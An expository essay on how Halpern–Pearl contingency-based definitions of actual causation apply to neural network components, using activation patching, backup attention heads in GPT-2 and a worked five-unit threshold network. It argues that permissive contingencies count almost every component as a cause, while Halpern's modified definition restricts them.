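# How contingency-based definitions of actual causation count almost every neural network component as a cause, and what can restrict them

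## Actual causes and contingencies in a neural network

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as a dropped match and the forest fire it started. General causation concerns tendencies, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed one of the most influential definitions of actual causation, in which an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some suitable change to the surrounding circumstances.

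Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, similarly ask which neurons were responsible for a particular answer to a prompt. They also investigate this in the same way, by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes. The Halpern–Pearl definitions seem to suit this method, but they explain very little here because they require only "some suitable change", and a large network allows so many changes that almost any part of it can qualify as a cause.

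### A network read as a causal model

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2000, revised until 2005) describes the world with variables and equations. Exogenous variables represent assumed background conditions, such as whether the wood is dry. Endogenous variables are the ones under study, and each has a structural equation that computes its value from other variables. A structural equation runs in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. If X = U + Y, then raising Y raises X, but forcing X to some value doesn't change Y. An intervention forces a variable to a value by replacing its equation with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, which determines the value of every endogenous variable if the model has no feedback loops.

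A trained network running on one input fits this scheme easily. The input is the context, and each activation, meaning the value a unit produces during the run, is an endogenous variable. Its structural equation is the arithmetic that computes it from earlier activations, with the trained weights as constants. Information flows from the first layer to the last, so running the network solves the equations in order. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph in this way. Networks suit this analysis better than forests in one respect, because anyone who has the weights has the exact equations and can repeat the same run as often as they like with one number changed.

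The scheme leaves open which parts of the network to treat as variables. Candidates include single neurons, attention heads (units that move information from one position in the text to another), whole layers, and learned features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained model has picked out. Any such unit is a component. The choice of variables matters because an event can be a cause in one causal model but not in a closely related one. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better.

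Interpretability researchers call their interventions patching. Suppose the input is "The dog" and the network prefers "is" to "are" as the next word. A researcher runs "The dogs" as well, records the activation of one neuron, then reruns "The dog" with that recorded number written in. Zero and the neuron's average over many texts are other common replacement values. Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure of the result, the indirect effect:

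IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the component, z₁ is its value in the normal run, z₂ is the replacement value, and "do" marks an intervention. The quantity m is whatever the researcher measures in the output, often the margin, which is the network's score for its answer minus the highest score for any other answer. Actual causation needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and the natural one is the network's answer, which stays the same as long as the margin is above zero.

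### The but-for test and two ways it fails

The lawyers' test for a cause asks whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, puts it formally. Write (M, u) ⊨ ψ for "statement ψ is true in model M in context u", and [X ← x′]ψ for "ψ would be true if an intervention set X to x′". Then X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both X = x and φ actually hold, and some other value x′ gives

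(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ

where ¬φ means that φ does not happen. The alternative x′ is the contrast value. In a network the test says: patch one component, let everything after it recompute, and see whether any replacement value changes the answer.

Halpern's first example is a forest fire. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a lit match (MD = 1), and the forest burns (FF = 1). If the fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). Setting either variable to 0 gives FF = 0, so the lightning and the match are both but-for causes. If either is enough, the fire is overdetermined, and the equation is FF = max(L, MD). Setting only one variable to 0 leaves FF = 1, because the other event still burns the forest. Neither event is then a but-for cause, and the forest seems to have burned without a cause.

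In the second example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw also fails the but-for test. But unlike in the first example, hardly anyone wants to treat the two throwers alike, because Suzy's throw broke the bottle and pre-empted Billy's.

### Mueller's argument and what followed

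Patching one component at a time is the but-for test applied to a network, so it ought to fail in both of these ways, and Mueller (2024) argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that it does. Suppose two neurons, A₁ and A₂, both feed a third neuron B that saturates, so that either input alone drives B almost to the level that triggers some behaviour and the second adds almost nothing. Patching either neuron alone barely changes B, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Mueller expected such redundancy to be common, since a layer contains many neurons with similar effects and engineers can prune networks without losing much performance.

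Researchers had already found pre-emption in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Some of its attention heads, called backup heads, take over a job only after an experimenter knocks out the heads that normally do it. The wider tendency of later layers to compensate for damage is called the Hydra effect. Ordinary ablation misses the backup component in such a pair. Where the backup compensates fully, ablation also misses the primary component, because removing it changes nothing either, as with Suzy. Mueller thought that ablation would find the primary.

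Mueller also conceded that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, as in the forest-fire example, in a large language model. Mueller suspected that components' contributions usually add up, in which case each component has its own measurable effect.

Two years later, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which Mueller co-authored, measured the masking in GPT-2. The model was given sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right name is Mary. Several "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When the experimenter starts from a prompt with no repeated name and restores a single head, L9H9 has the largest effect of the model's 144 heads, raising the score for the right name by 2.575 relative to the wrong one. Removing L9H9 from the normal run lowers the score by only 0.294,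 the twelfth-largest effect. The difference of 2.281 is an interaction, the part of the head's effect that depends on what the rest of the network is doing. A backup head, L10H2, follows the Billy pattern. Removing it lowers the score by 0.05 while the name movers work and by 0.31 once they are gone. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect either way, so "backup" evidently covers more than one mechanism. The paper concludes that only a full search over combinations of components is guaranteed to control for interactions, and that no one can run such a search exactly on a current model.

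The forest-fire kind has also been studied. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a given task, as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. They prove that "noising", which starts from the normal run and inserts activations from a corrupted input, cannot recover a complete OR gate. "Denoising", which starts from the corrupted run and restores normal activations, recovers OR gates but misses parts of AND gates. In the language-model circuits they extracted, OR gates typically joined several backup routes for the same function, which partly supplies the examples Mueller lacked.

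*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network that has two internal nodes, each copying the input, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing either node alone reproduces the output perfectly, so matching the output cannot settle which circuit is the right one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs pairs of inputs on which patching in any single component is sufficient for the behaviour, but removing any single component never stops it. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) argues that activations may have played a causal role even if the behaviour survives an intervention on them.

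Denoising works on an OR gate because it starts with the other input turned off. If there is no lightning and no match, restoring the lightning makes the forest burn. The experimenter has changed a second variable, the match, to expose the fire's dependence on the lightning. Halpern and Pearl built their definition of actual causation on this step.

### Three definitions

A contingency is a set of variables other than the candidate cause, together with the values at which the tester holds them while changing the candidate cause. Halpern and Pearl introduce the idea with two fires advancing on a house, where fire A arrives first and burns it down. Under the contingency that fire B never started, the burning of the house depends on fire A. But under the contingency that fire A never started, it also depends on fire B, which burned nothing. Contingencies therefore identify causes that a test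 without them would miss, but they also count some things as causes that are not. Halpern and Pearl wanted to admit only contingencies that do not interfere with the causal processes actually at work, and most of the difficulty since has been in defining that condition.

The definition has three versions: the original (2001), the updated (2005) and Halpern's modified version (2015). All have three clauses and differ only in the second. Below, X is the candidate cause (one or more variables), x is its actual value, and φ is the outcome.

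- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on the candidate under a permitted contingency. The versions below spell this out.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this clause, if dropping a cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping a cigarette and sneezing.

The original definition has a two-part AC2:

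- AC2(a): the endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z and W, with X inside Z, and there are values x′ and w such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC2(b): for every subset Z′ of Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ, where z stands for the actual values of the variables in Z.

W is the set of variables in the contingency, and w is the set of values at which the tester holds them, which may differ from their actual values. AC2(a) is the but-for test under that contingency. AC2(b) requires that the outcome occur when the candidate is back at its actual value and the contingency is still in force, and that it still occur no matter which of the remaining variables the tester also resets to their actual values.

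The updated definition keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the second part:

- AC2(bᵘ): for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ.

AC2(bᵘ) also requires the outcome to survive when only part of the contingency is imposed. Mark Hopkins and Pearl had found a case that needs this requirement. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of death because the death depends on it in the contingency where B shoots and C does not. Under AC2(bᵘ), the prisoner must also die when C is stopped from shooting but B still does not shoot, as he actually did not. In that case the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is not a cause.

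The modified definition replaces both parts with a single condition:

- AC2(aᵐ): there is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and a contrast value x′, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.

The formula is the same as in AC2(a), but w now stands for the actual values of W, so other variables can be held fixed only at the values they actually had. No sufficiency condition is needed, because restoring X while W keeps its actual values reproduces the actual run. In every version, a triple (W, w, x′) that satisfies the first part of AC2 is a witness, and the state of all the variables under it is the witness world. Any but-for cause satisfies all three definitions with W empty.

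### The rock-throwers again

If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, the story has the same structure as the forest fire in which either cause is enough, and no definition can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. The model also has to represent which rock hits the bottle. Let ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. Then SH = ST, BH is 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and BS is 1 if SH or BH is 1.

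| Setting | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy, AC2(a): hold BT at 0, change ST to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy, AC2(a): hold ST at 0, change BT to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy, AC2(b): hold ST at 0, restore BT to 1 and BH to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy, AC2(aᵐ): freeze BH at 0, change ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy, AC2(aᵐ): change BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

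Under the original definition, Suzy's throw and Billy's throw both satisfy AC2(a), each under the contingency that the other person does not throw. Suzy's throw also satisfies AC2(b), because when she throws and Billy does not, the bottle shatters whichever other variables are returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails AC2(b). If he throws, Suzy does not, and BH is returned to its actual value of 0, then his rock does not hit and the bottle does not shatter.

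Halpern leaves the other contingencies for Billy to the reader, but one argument covers them all. Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH. The bottle survives in the witness world only if SH is 0, and SH does not depend on his throw. So once BH is also 0, whether the contingency sets it to 0 or it is restored to its actual value, nothing hits the bottle even if Billy throws.

The modified definition gives the same results more directly. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Holding variables at their actual values cannot make the shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does. The scenario that shows Suzy's throw to be a cause, in which Billy throws but does not hit, is the same one that ruled out Billy's throw under AC2(b).

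Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tested freezing on GPT-2's name movers. They patched groups of heads while pinning components further downstream at their values from the normal run, so that backups could not compensate. (They use "witness" for the pinned components alone.) Without pinning, the backups scored 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14. With pinning, averaged over many choices of what to pin, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This order is the intuitive one, although the backups, unlike Billy, keep a good part of their score. In an automatic search for circuits, however, pinning every eligible head worsened all three of the team's quality measures on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and improved only one of the three on Qwen3-1.7B.

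### Parts of causes

In the overdetermined fire, the lightning alone is not a cause under AC2(aᵐ). With the match frozen at its actual value of 1, removing the lightning leaves the forest burning, and the model has nothing else to freeze. The fire is prevented only if both the lightning and the match are removed, so the actual cause is the pair L = 1 and MD = 1. Halpern calls each member of such a minimal set part of a cause. Under the two older definitions, each is a cause in its own right, because the tester may set the other to 0. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to a part.

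Neurons in language models often seem to be in this position. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that goes from The Lion King to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, overwriting the neurons in each subset with their activations from the first-step question (whose answer in this example is Simba). Overwriting all 12 moved the model's preference to the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 20 of those 28, no single neuron of the 12 was enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one model, and seven and eight in the other two.

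Mueller's guess that the effects add up was roughly right here. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects fits the subset results well, with a median R² between 0.84 and 0.90 depending on the model. The but-for test still misses these neurons because no single neuron's effect is large enough to overcome the margin. Every subset that changes the answer satisfies AC2(aᵐ) with nothing else held fixed, so it must contain an actual cause, and each neuron in that cause is a cause or part of one. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer, so the twelve neurons in those cases contain at least two separate causes. Twelve neurons drawn at random never changed the answer. The experiment therefore still distinguishes influential neurons from ordinary ones, as long as the tester holds nothing else fixed.

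### The number of contingencies

Contingencies put that discrimination at risk. Suppose there are n other components and each can take k values. Under the original definition, each can run freely or be fixed at any of its k values, which gives (k + 1)ⁿ contingencies to try for every contrast value. Under the modified definition, each can run freely or be held at its actual value, which gives 2ⁿ. For one attention head in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 143 other heads, that is about 10⁴³ contingencies. Models have far more neurons than heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its feedforward layers for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a ten-token prompt gives more than four million variables.

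Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, say this explosion is why exact checking stops at toy-sized models. A faster computer would not solve the other problem. AC2 requires only that some contingency works, so a far-fetched one counts as much as an ordinary one. Urbaniak and colleagues compare a man who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump with a man who drops it two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. The definition counts the match as a cause in both stories because each has some witness.

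The rock-throwing model has five variables, so a reader can judge by eye which contingencies are fair. Nobody can do that for a language model, which has millions of variables to hold fixed or change. It is therefore an open question which contingencies should count.

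## Why almost every component passes the test

The original and updated definitions let the tester first set the rest of the network so that it is close to giving a different answer, and then alter the candidate component. A very small alteration is then enough to change the answer, so a component with a very small effect can pass. This is easiest to see in a network that decides by adding up numbers.

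### A threshold on a weighted sum

Unit i has activation aᵢ and weight wᵢ, and contributes cᵢ = wᵢaᵢ to a total. With a constant b, called the bias, the margin is

m = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

and the output is "yes" if m is above 0 and "no" otherwise. Suppose the output is "yes", and let X be any unit whose contribution c is positive. If c is at least as large as m, switching X off turns the output to "no", so X is a but-for cause. If c is smaller than m, the other units would have produced "yes" without X, and X needs a contingency. The tester can always build one if the other contributions can go low enough:

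1. Lower the contributions of other units until the margin has dropped to some m′ that is above 0 but no larger than c.
2. Set X to 0. The margin is now m′ − c, which is 0 or less, so the output is "no" and AC2(a) holds.
3. Give X back its actual value and leave the other units lowered. The margin is m′ again and the output is "yes". No unit lies between X and the output, so there is nothing else to reset, and AC2(b) holds.
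4. Undo some of the lowering, in any combination. Each undone change raises the margin, so it stays between m′ and m. The output is still "yes", and AC2(bᵘ) holds.

The size of c matters only in step 1. A unit that supplies a thousandth of the margin passes, as does one that supplies half of it, but for the smaller unit the tester has to bring the network closer to the point where its output changes.

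Halpern and Pearl added AC2(b) to counteract the "permissiveness" of AC2(a). In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern wrote that the prisoner example had shown the original limits on contingencies to be "too liberal". The updated clause rules out the contingency in that example because it combines a change that helps to kill the prisoner (B shoots) with one that helps to save him (C does not shoot), and the second alone would let him live. In the weighted sum, every change pushes in the same direction, so checking partial changes excludes nothing.

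### Five units

An example network has five units, A to E, whose activations are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. Units A to D have weight +1, E has weight −1, and the bias is −1. The margin is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 5, so the output is "yes". Activations cannot be negative, as in the many real networks that replace negative values with 0. We first assume that a unit can only keep its value or go to 0, as in a simple ablation experiment.

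| Unit | Contribution | Margin with only this unit at 0 | Contingency: other units set to 0 | Margin under the contingency | Margin with this unit at 0 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 2 | B | 3 | 0 |
| B | +2 | 3 | A | 2 | 0 |
| C | +2 | 3 | A | 2 | 0 |
| D | +1 | 4 | B and C | 1 | 0 |
| E | −2 | 7 | none works | – | – |

No unit is a but-for cause, because the margin stays positive whichever one the tester removes. Yet A, B, C and D are all causes under the original and updated definitions. For D, switching off B alone or C alone leaves a margin of 3, and switching off both leaves 1, so every partial version of the contingency still gives "yes". E is not a cause, because its activation subtracts from the margin. If the output is "no" with E at 0, it is also "no" with E back at 2, so AC2(b) fails.

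The updated clause rejects one contingency that the original accepts. Suppose the tester checks A by switching off all four other units. The margin is 2 with A on and −1 with A off, which satisfies AC2(a) and AC2(b). The updated clause rejects this contingency because switching off only B, C and D makes the margin 0 and the output "no", even though A is on. Step 4 does not apply here because switching off E raises the margin. A still counts as a cause, because the updated clause accepts switching off B alone.

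Halpern and Pearl also defined a strong cause, which must produce the outcome however the variables in the contingency are set, as long as the candidate has its actual value. They thought this definition was too strong in the cases where it disagreed with their main one. A, B, C and D are all strong causes under the contingencies in the table, because a supporting unit lowers the margin most when it is switched off, and the output stays the same even then.

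The other four units can each stay on or go off, which makes 16 combinations, and D passes the test because it decides the output in just one of them. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) object that definitions of this kind are "all-or-nothing", because a single permissible contingency is enough to make something a cause. In their example, 11 people all vote for the same candidate. The original and updated definitions count each vote as a cause of the win, although no single vote was necessary or sufficient.

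Their own account, which they base on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, averages over all the states that the other variables could be in. In the five-unit network, the output is "yes" in 12 of the 16 combinations of the other units' states when D is on, and in 11 when D is off. For A, the figures are 15 and 8. For E, they are 9 and 14, so E works against the answer. The definitions put A and D in the same class, but by this average A matters seven times as much. However, the average gives every combination equal weight, including any that the network never enters.

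### The range of allowed values

So far the tester could only switch units off. If activations can take any non-negative value, raising E alone, the one unit that pushes towards "no", from 2 to 7 reduces the margin from 5 to 0 and changes the output to "no". This makes E a but-for cause of the "yes", and therefore a cause under all three definitions. No other unit is a but-for cause, since A, B, C and D cannot go below 0 and raising them only increases the margin.

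The same reasoning applies to units that were silent during the run. A silent unit with a negative weight is a but-for cause, because a high enough activation would have changed the answer. When values can be set freely in this kind of network, the updated definition is certain to exclude only silent units with positive weights and units with a weight of zero.

The verdict on E is sensible if it names the contrast, as Halpern and Pearl suggest doing in statements like "Susan's running rather than walking caused her fall". E's activation being 2 rather than 7 caused the "yes", which is true and may be useful to know. The bare statement that E caused the "yes" leaves out the 7, and a reader will naturally assume the contrast is 0. The definition does not require the tester to report which contrast was used, or to show that E's activation ever gets as high as 7 in the network.

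Whether a variable counts as a cause also depends on which values the other variables in the contingency can take. Halpern describes two companies that dump pollutant into a river, 100 kg from company A and 60 kg from company B, where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Company A is a but-for cause, while company B made no difference, since A's 100 kg would have killed the fish anyway. If A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kg, B is not a cause under any of the definitions. But if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kg, B becomes a cause under the original and updated definitions. With A at 50 kg, the fish die if B dumps its 60 kg and live if it does not. Halpern is unsure what the right answer is, and notes that B would usually be considered a contributing cause in law.

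*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) finds the same thing in an example from the legal literature, where one defendant discharged 15 units of effluent and another discharged 13. The second discharge becomes a cause if the first defendant could have discharged any whole number of units up to 15.

Changing the bias from −1 to +1 makes the five units behave like the polluters, with a margin of 7. If units can only be on or off, D is no longer a cause, because the other units' contributions never add up to the total at which D's single point would decide the output. If E can take any value, D is a cause again, because raising E from 2 to 8 brings the margin down to 1. Real activations vary almost continuously, so a neural network resembles the version of the river example in which company A can dump any amount.

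### A loosely described outcome

AC2(a) requires only that the outcome fail to happen, which can occur in many ways. Halpern illustrates the effect with an election described by the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the original and updated definitions count all 17 votes for A as causes of A's victory, but neither vote for B. If a third candidate, C, also runs and gets no votes, the two votes for B become causes of A's victory.

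The contingency is that 8 of A's voters switch to C, which makes the result 9–2–8. If one of B's voters also switches to C, A and C tie at 9 and A does not win. If that voter returns to B, A wins, even if some of the 8 return to A. With two candidates, a voter who left B could only go to A, so leaving B could not stop A from winning.

Halpern and Pearl's contrastive version of the definition avoids this result by replacing "the outcome does not happen" in AC2(a) with a named alternative. For example, a vote for B is not a cause of "A won rather than B". In any contingency where B wins without that vote, B also wins with it, so the vote fails AC2(b). The votes for B are causes only of "A won rather than tying with C".

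A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, almost all of which are possible third candidates. Suppose that after "The dog" the scores are 10 for "is", 7 for "are" and 1 for "banana", and that one neuron has added 1 to "is", 2 to "are" and nothing to "banana". The neuron reduced the lead of "is" over "are", the only other token with a close score, from 4 to 3. But if the tester changes other components until "banana" scores 9.5, removing the neuron lowers "is" to 9, and the model outputs "banana". With the neuron back, it outputs "is". The neuron therefore counts as a cause of the original output "is", because it would have kept "is" above "banana" under those changes.

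A neuron escapes this argument only if it favours the chosen token over none of its rivals, which is rare because there are tens of thousands of them. Researchers who patch components usually avoid the problem by measuring one contrast. In *Slaying the Hydra*, for instance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the outcome as the score of the correct answer minus the score of one particular wrong answer. This fixes the outcome but adds no restriction on the choice of contingencies or values.

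### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network has units between the candidate and the output, so the tester has something to reset under AC2(b). Resetting such a variable ruled out Billy's throw, but it need not rule out many components of a deep network, because the tester can avoid this restriction by using a single unit.

Let U be a neuron in the last layer, whose only effect is to add to the final scores, and let X be any other component. Suppose that, with U fixed, some contrast value of X lowers the margin by an amount δ, however small. If U is set so that the margin lies between 0 and δ when X has its actual value, changing X to the contrast value changes the answer, so AC2(a) holds. When X is back at its actual value, every unit except U computes what it did in the actual run, so resetting those units changes nothing and the margin stays positive. The contingency sets only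 U, so its only partial version is the actual run. AC2(bᵘ) therefore holds too.

So in a deep network with an additive last layer, any component that can lower the margin at all is a cause under the updated definition, provided U can take the value needed. Billy's throw is not a cause because cancelling it changes nothing while Suzy's rock is on its way, so δ is exactly 0. The backup head L10H2 in GPT-2 would count as a cause, because removing it has a small effect even while the name movers are working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues remark in *Slaying the Hydra* that most of a model's heads do nothing for any given task. A practical researcher would treat an effect of 0.0001 as nothing, but it satisfies AC2 just as well as an effect of 5 does.

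Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, propose a definition that blocks this use of U. They allow non-actual values in a contingency but require the candidate and the contingency to be minimal together, meaning that no smaller part of the combined set could change the outcome under any assignment of values. U could change the answer by itself if the tester pushed its value further, so it cannot be part of the contingency. The definition also rules out the contingency in the prisoner example, because stopping C from shooting is enough to save the prisoner. All five units can still pass, though. Setting A or B alone to 0 does not turn the output to "no", but setting both to 0 does, so both pass. C and D pass with the contingencies in the table, and E passes without any contingency if its activation can rise to 7.

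Some components fail the updated definition. A component with no route to the output fails because its value makes no difference under any contingency. When a language model predicts the word after a ten-token prompt, the last layer's feedforward neurons at the first nine positions have no such route. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are about 129,000 of the 4.6 million feedforward neurons, or 3%. Every component fails if the network cannot produce a different answer, for example because the bias is positive and no unit has a negative weight. Bounded activations can also rule out a different answer when the margin is larger than the most the other units could subtract from it.

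Normalisation layers make the argument harder to apply inside the network. They rescale the vector of activations to a standard size before it enters the next layer. Raising one component therefore shrinks the share of all the others, and even a huge activation can change a later unit's input only by a limited amount. As a result, a tester cannot lower one contribution inside the network without affecting the others. The final rescaling is less of a problem because it divides all the scores by the same positive number. Apart from a fixed offset that some models add afterwards, this cannot change which token has the highest score, so the argument with U still holds.

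The four-step derivation also assumed that contributions add up. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan et al.) shows when this assumption is reasonable. A component's interaction with the rest of the network is zero if their effects on the output are additive. Otherwise, its size depends on how far the patch moves the activations and how sharply the later layers curve between the old and new values. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component. In trained models, effects are not always additive. If they were, ranking attention heads by removal and by restoration would always give the same order. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation between the two rankings in GPT-2 medium was as low as 0.15. It was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ by a single word.

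Step 4 is the most vulnerable to interactions, because it assumes that part of a change does less damage than the whole. The same paper reports a counterexample in GPT-2 small. Patching all 144 heads lowered the score difference between the two names by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. A contingency may therefore preserve the answer when imposed in full but change it when imposed in part, and AC2(bᵘ) would reject that contingency. This limits which large contingencies a tester can use, but it does not affect the argument with U, which never needs more than one unit.

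Interactions can also make it meaningless to ask whether a unit supported or opposed the output. Albantakis and colleagues discuss a unit that fires when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If either input is held fixed, changing the other changes the output, so both inputs are but-for causes. Averaged over the other input's states, however, each input has no effect. Neither input supports the output in the sense that step 1 requires, but both pass the test.

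### A proposed score for circuits

At least one proposal, Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, would apply the definition directly to language models. It describes a test to identify which components caused the output on each input. Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims about circuits, and its general rule is that no single high score validates such a claim. The test had not been implemented in May 2026, when its page listed the script as a stub.

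If patching an attention head has an average effect of 0.5 over 100 inputs, the head may contribute moderately every time, or it may be decisive on half the inputs and irrelevant on the rest. These would be quite different mechanisms. To distinguish them, A11 proposes finding the actual causes on each input and reporting how often each component is one. According to its table, a component that is a cause on more than 80% of inputs has a "constitutive role", and one that is a cause on 20–50% belongs to a circuit that engages selectively.

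The problem comes from A11's version of AC2, which requires only that some values x′ and w′, imposed together, would change the output. This is AC2(a) without AC2(b), so it would count Billy's throw as a cause. It would also count E as a cause in the five-unit network when units can only be on or off, since setting A, B, C and E to 0 gives a margin of 0. E contributes nothing to that change, because setting A, B and C to 0 is enough. A component with no connection to the output would pass in the same way.

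Restoring AC2(b) would exclude the unconnected components but, by the argument with U, very few others. A11 interprets AC1 as requiring the component to be active on the input. If nearly every active component also passes AC2, a component's percentage score is roughly the share of inputs on which it is active. That is much simpler than a constitutive role, and a researcher can measure it by running the model without interventions. Attention heads almost always output something, so nearly all of them would score close to 100%. A11 associates a sparse mechanism with few components being causes on any given input, and that pattern would hardly ever appear.

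An actual program might report lower numbers, because it could not try every contingency. A11 suggests a greedy search that starts with all other components ablated and restores them one at a time until the output depends on the candidate. In the five-unit network, this search finds A, B and C at the first step, with all other units ablated. The updated definition rejects that contingency for A. The search finds D only if A and E are the first two units restored, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders. A low score for D would reflect the order in which the search restored the units, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a fact about the network.

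The two heads in A11's opening question differ in the size of their effects on individual inputs, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't include size. Listing the effect of patching each head on each of the 100 inputs would distinguish them, unless backup components hide the effect on some inputs.

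## Holding the other components at their actual values

In each argument that tiny contributors count as causes, the tester gave other components values they did not actually have. The tester switched off B and C to reveal D's effect, or set the last-layer neuron U so that the margin was almost zero. Halpern's modified definition forbids both steps because it lets the tester hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Halpern bases this rule on how people defend their verdict about Suzy. They point out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not, which are facts about what happened.

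### The prisoner and the lamp

In Hopkins and Pearl's prisoner example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl had to add a clause to their definition to keep A's loading from counting as a cause of the death. The modified definition doesn't need the clause, because when B's not shooting and C's shooting are held fixed, the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun. The loading isn't part of a larger cause either. Any set of changes that saves the prisoner must include stopping C, and stopping C is enough, so a set that also included the loading would not be minimal.

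Weslake gives another counterexample to the updated definition. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights when at least two switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. Moving either of the matching switches to 0 turns the lamp off, so both are but-for causes. The first switch matches neither of the others and seems irrelevant, but the updated definition counts it as a cause. If the tester moves the second switch to 1, the lamp is lit when the first switch is at 1 and dark when it is at 0. Returning the second switch to −1 with the first at 1 keeps the lamp lit, because the second switch then matches the third, so AC2(bᵘ) is satisfied. Under the modified definition, the second switch has to stay at −1, where it matches the third. The lamp then stays lit wherever the first switch is, so the first switch is not a cause.

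By the same reasoning, the two voters for B in the three-candidate election no longer count as causes. The tester also can no longer change U as part of a contingency. U could still be combined with the component being tested as a joint cause, but if changing U alone could have changed the answer, the minimality condition excludes that component.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) criticises this practice of collecting cases that a definition gets wrong and then writing a new definition that gets them right. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. A definition's usefulness for neural networks depends on how many components it excludes as causes, and the prisoner and lamp examples give little evidence of that.

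### Theorem 2.3

Halpern's Theorem 2.3 is the result that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. The proof converts one kind of witness into the other. Suppose that {X₁, …, Xₖ} is a cause under the modified definition. Changing all of these variables to their contrast values, with some set W frozen, prevents the outcome, and no smaller set of changes can do so under any choice of frozen variables. To show that X₁ is a cause under the older definitions:

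1. Take as the contingency X₂, …, Xₖ at their contrast values and W at its actual values. The older definitions permit this. If X₁ also goes to its contrast value, the result is the state in which the outcome fails, so AC2(a) holds.
2. Return X₁ to its actual value and suppose that the outcome still fails, perhaps after the tester has reset some further variables to their actual values. Then changing X₂, …, Xₖ was enough, since everything else the tester is holding has its actual value. That would be a smaller set satisfying AC2(aᵐ), which contradicts minimality. So AC2(b) holds.
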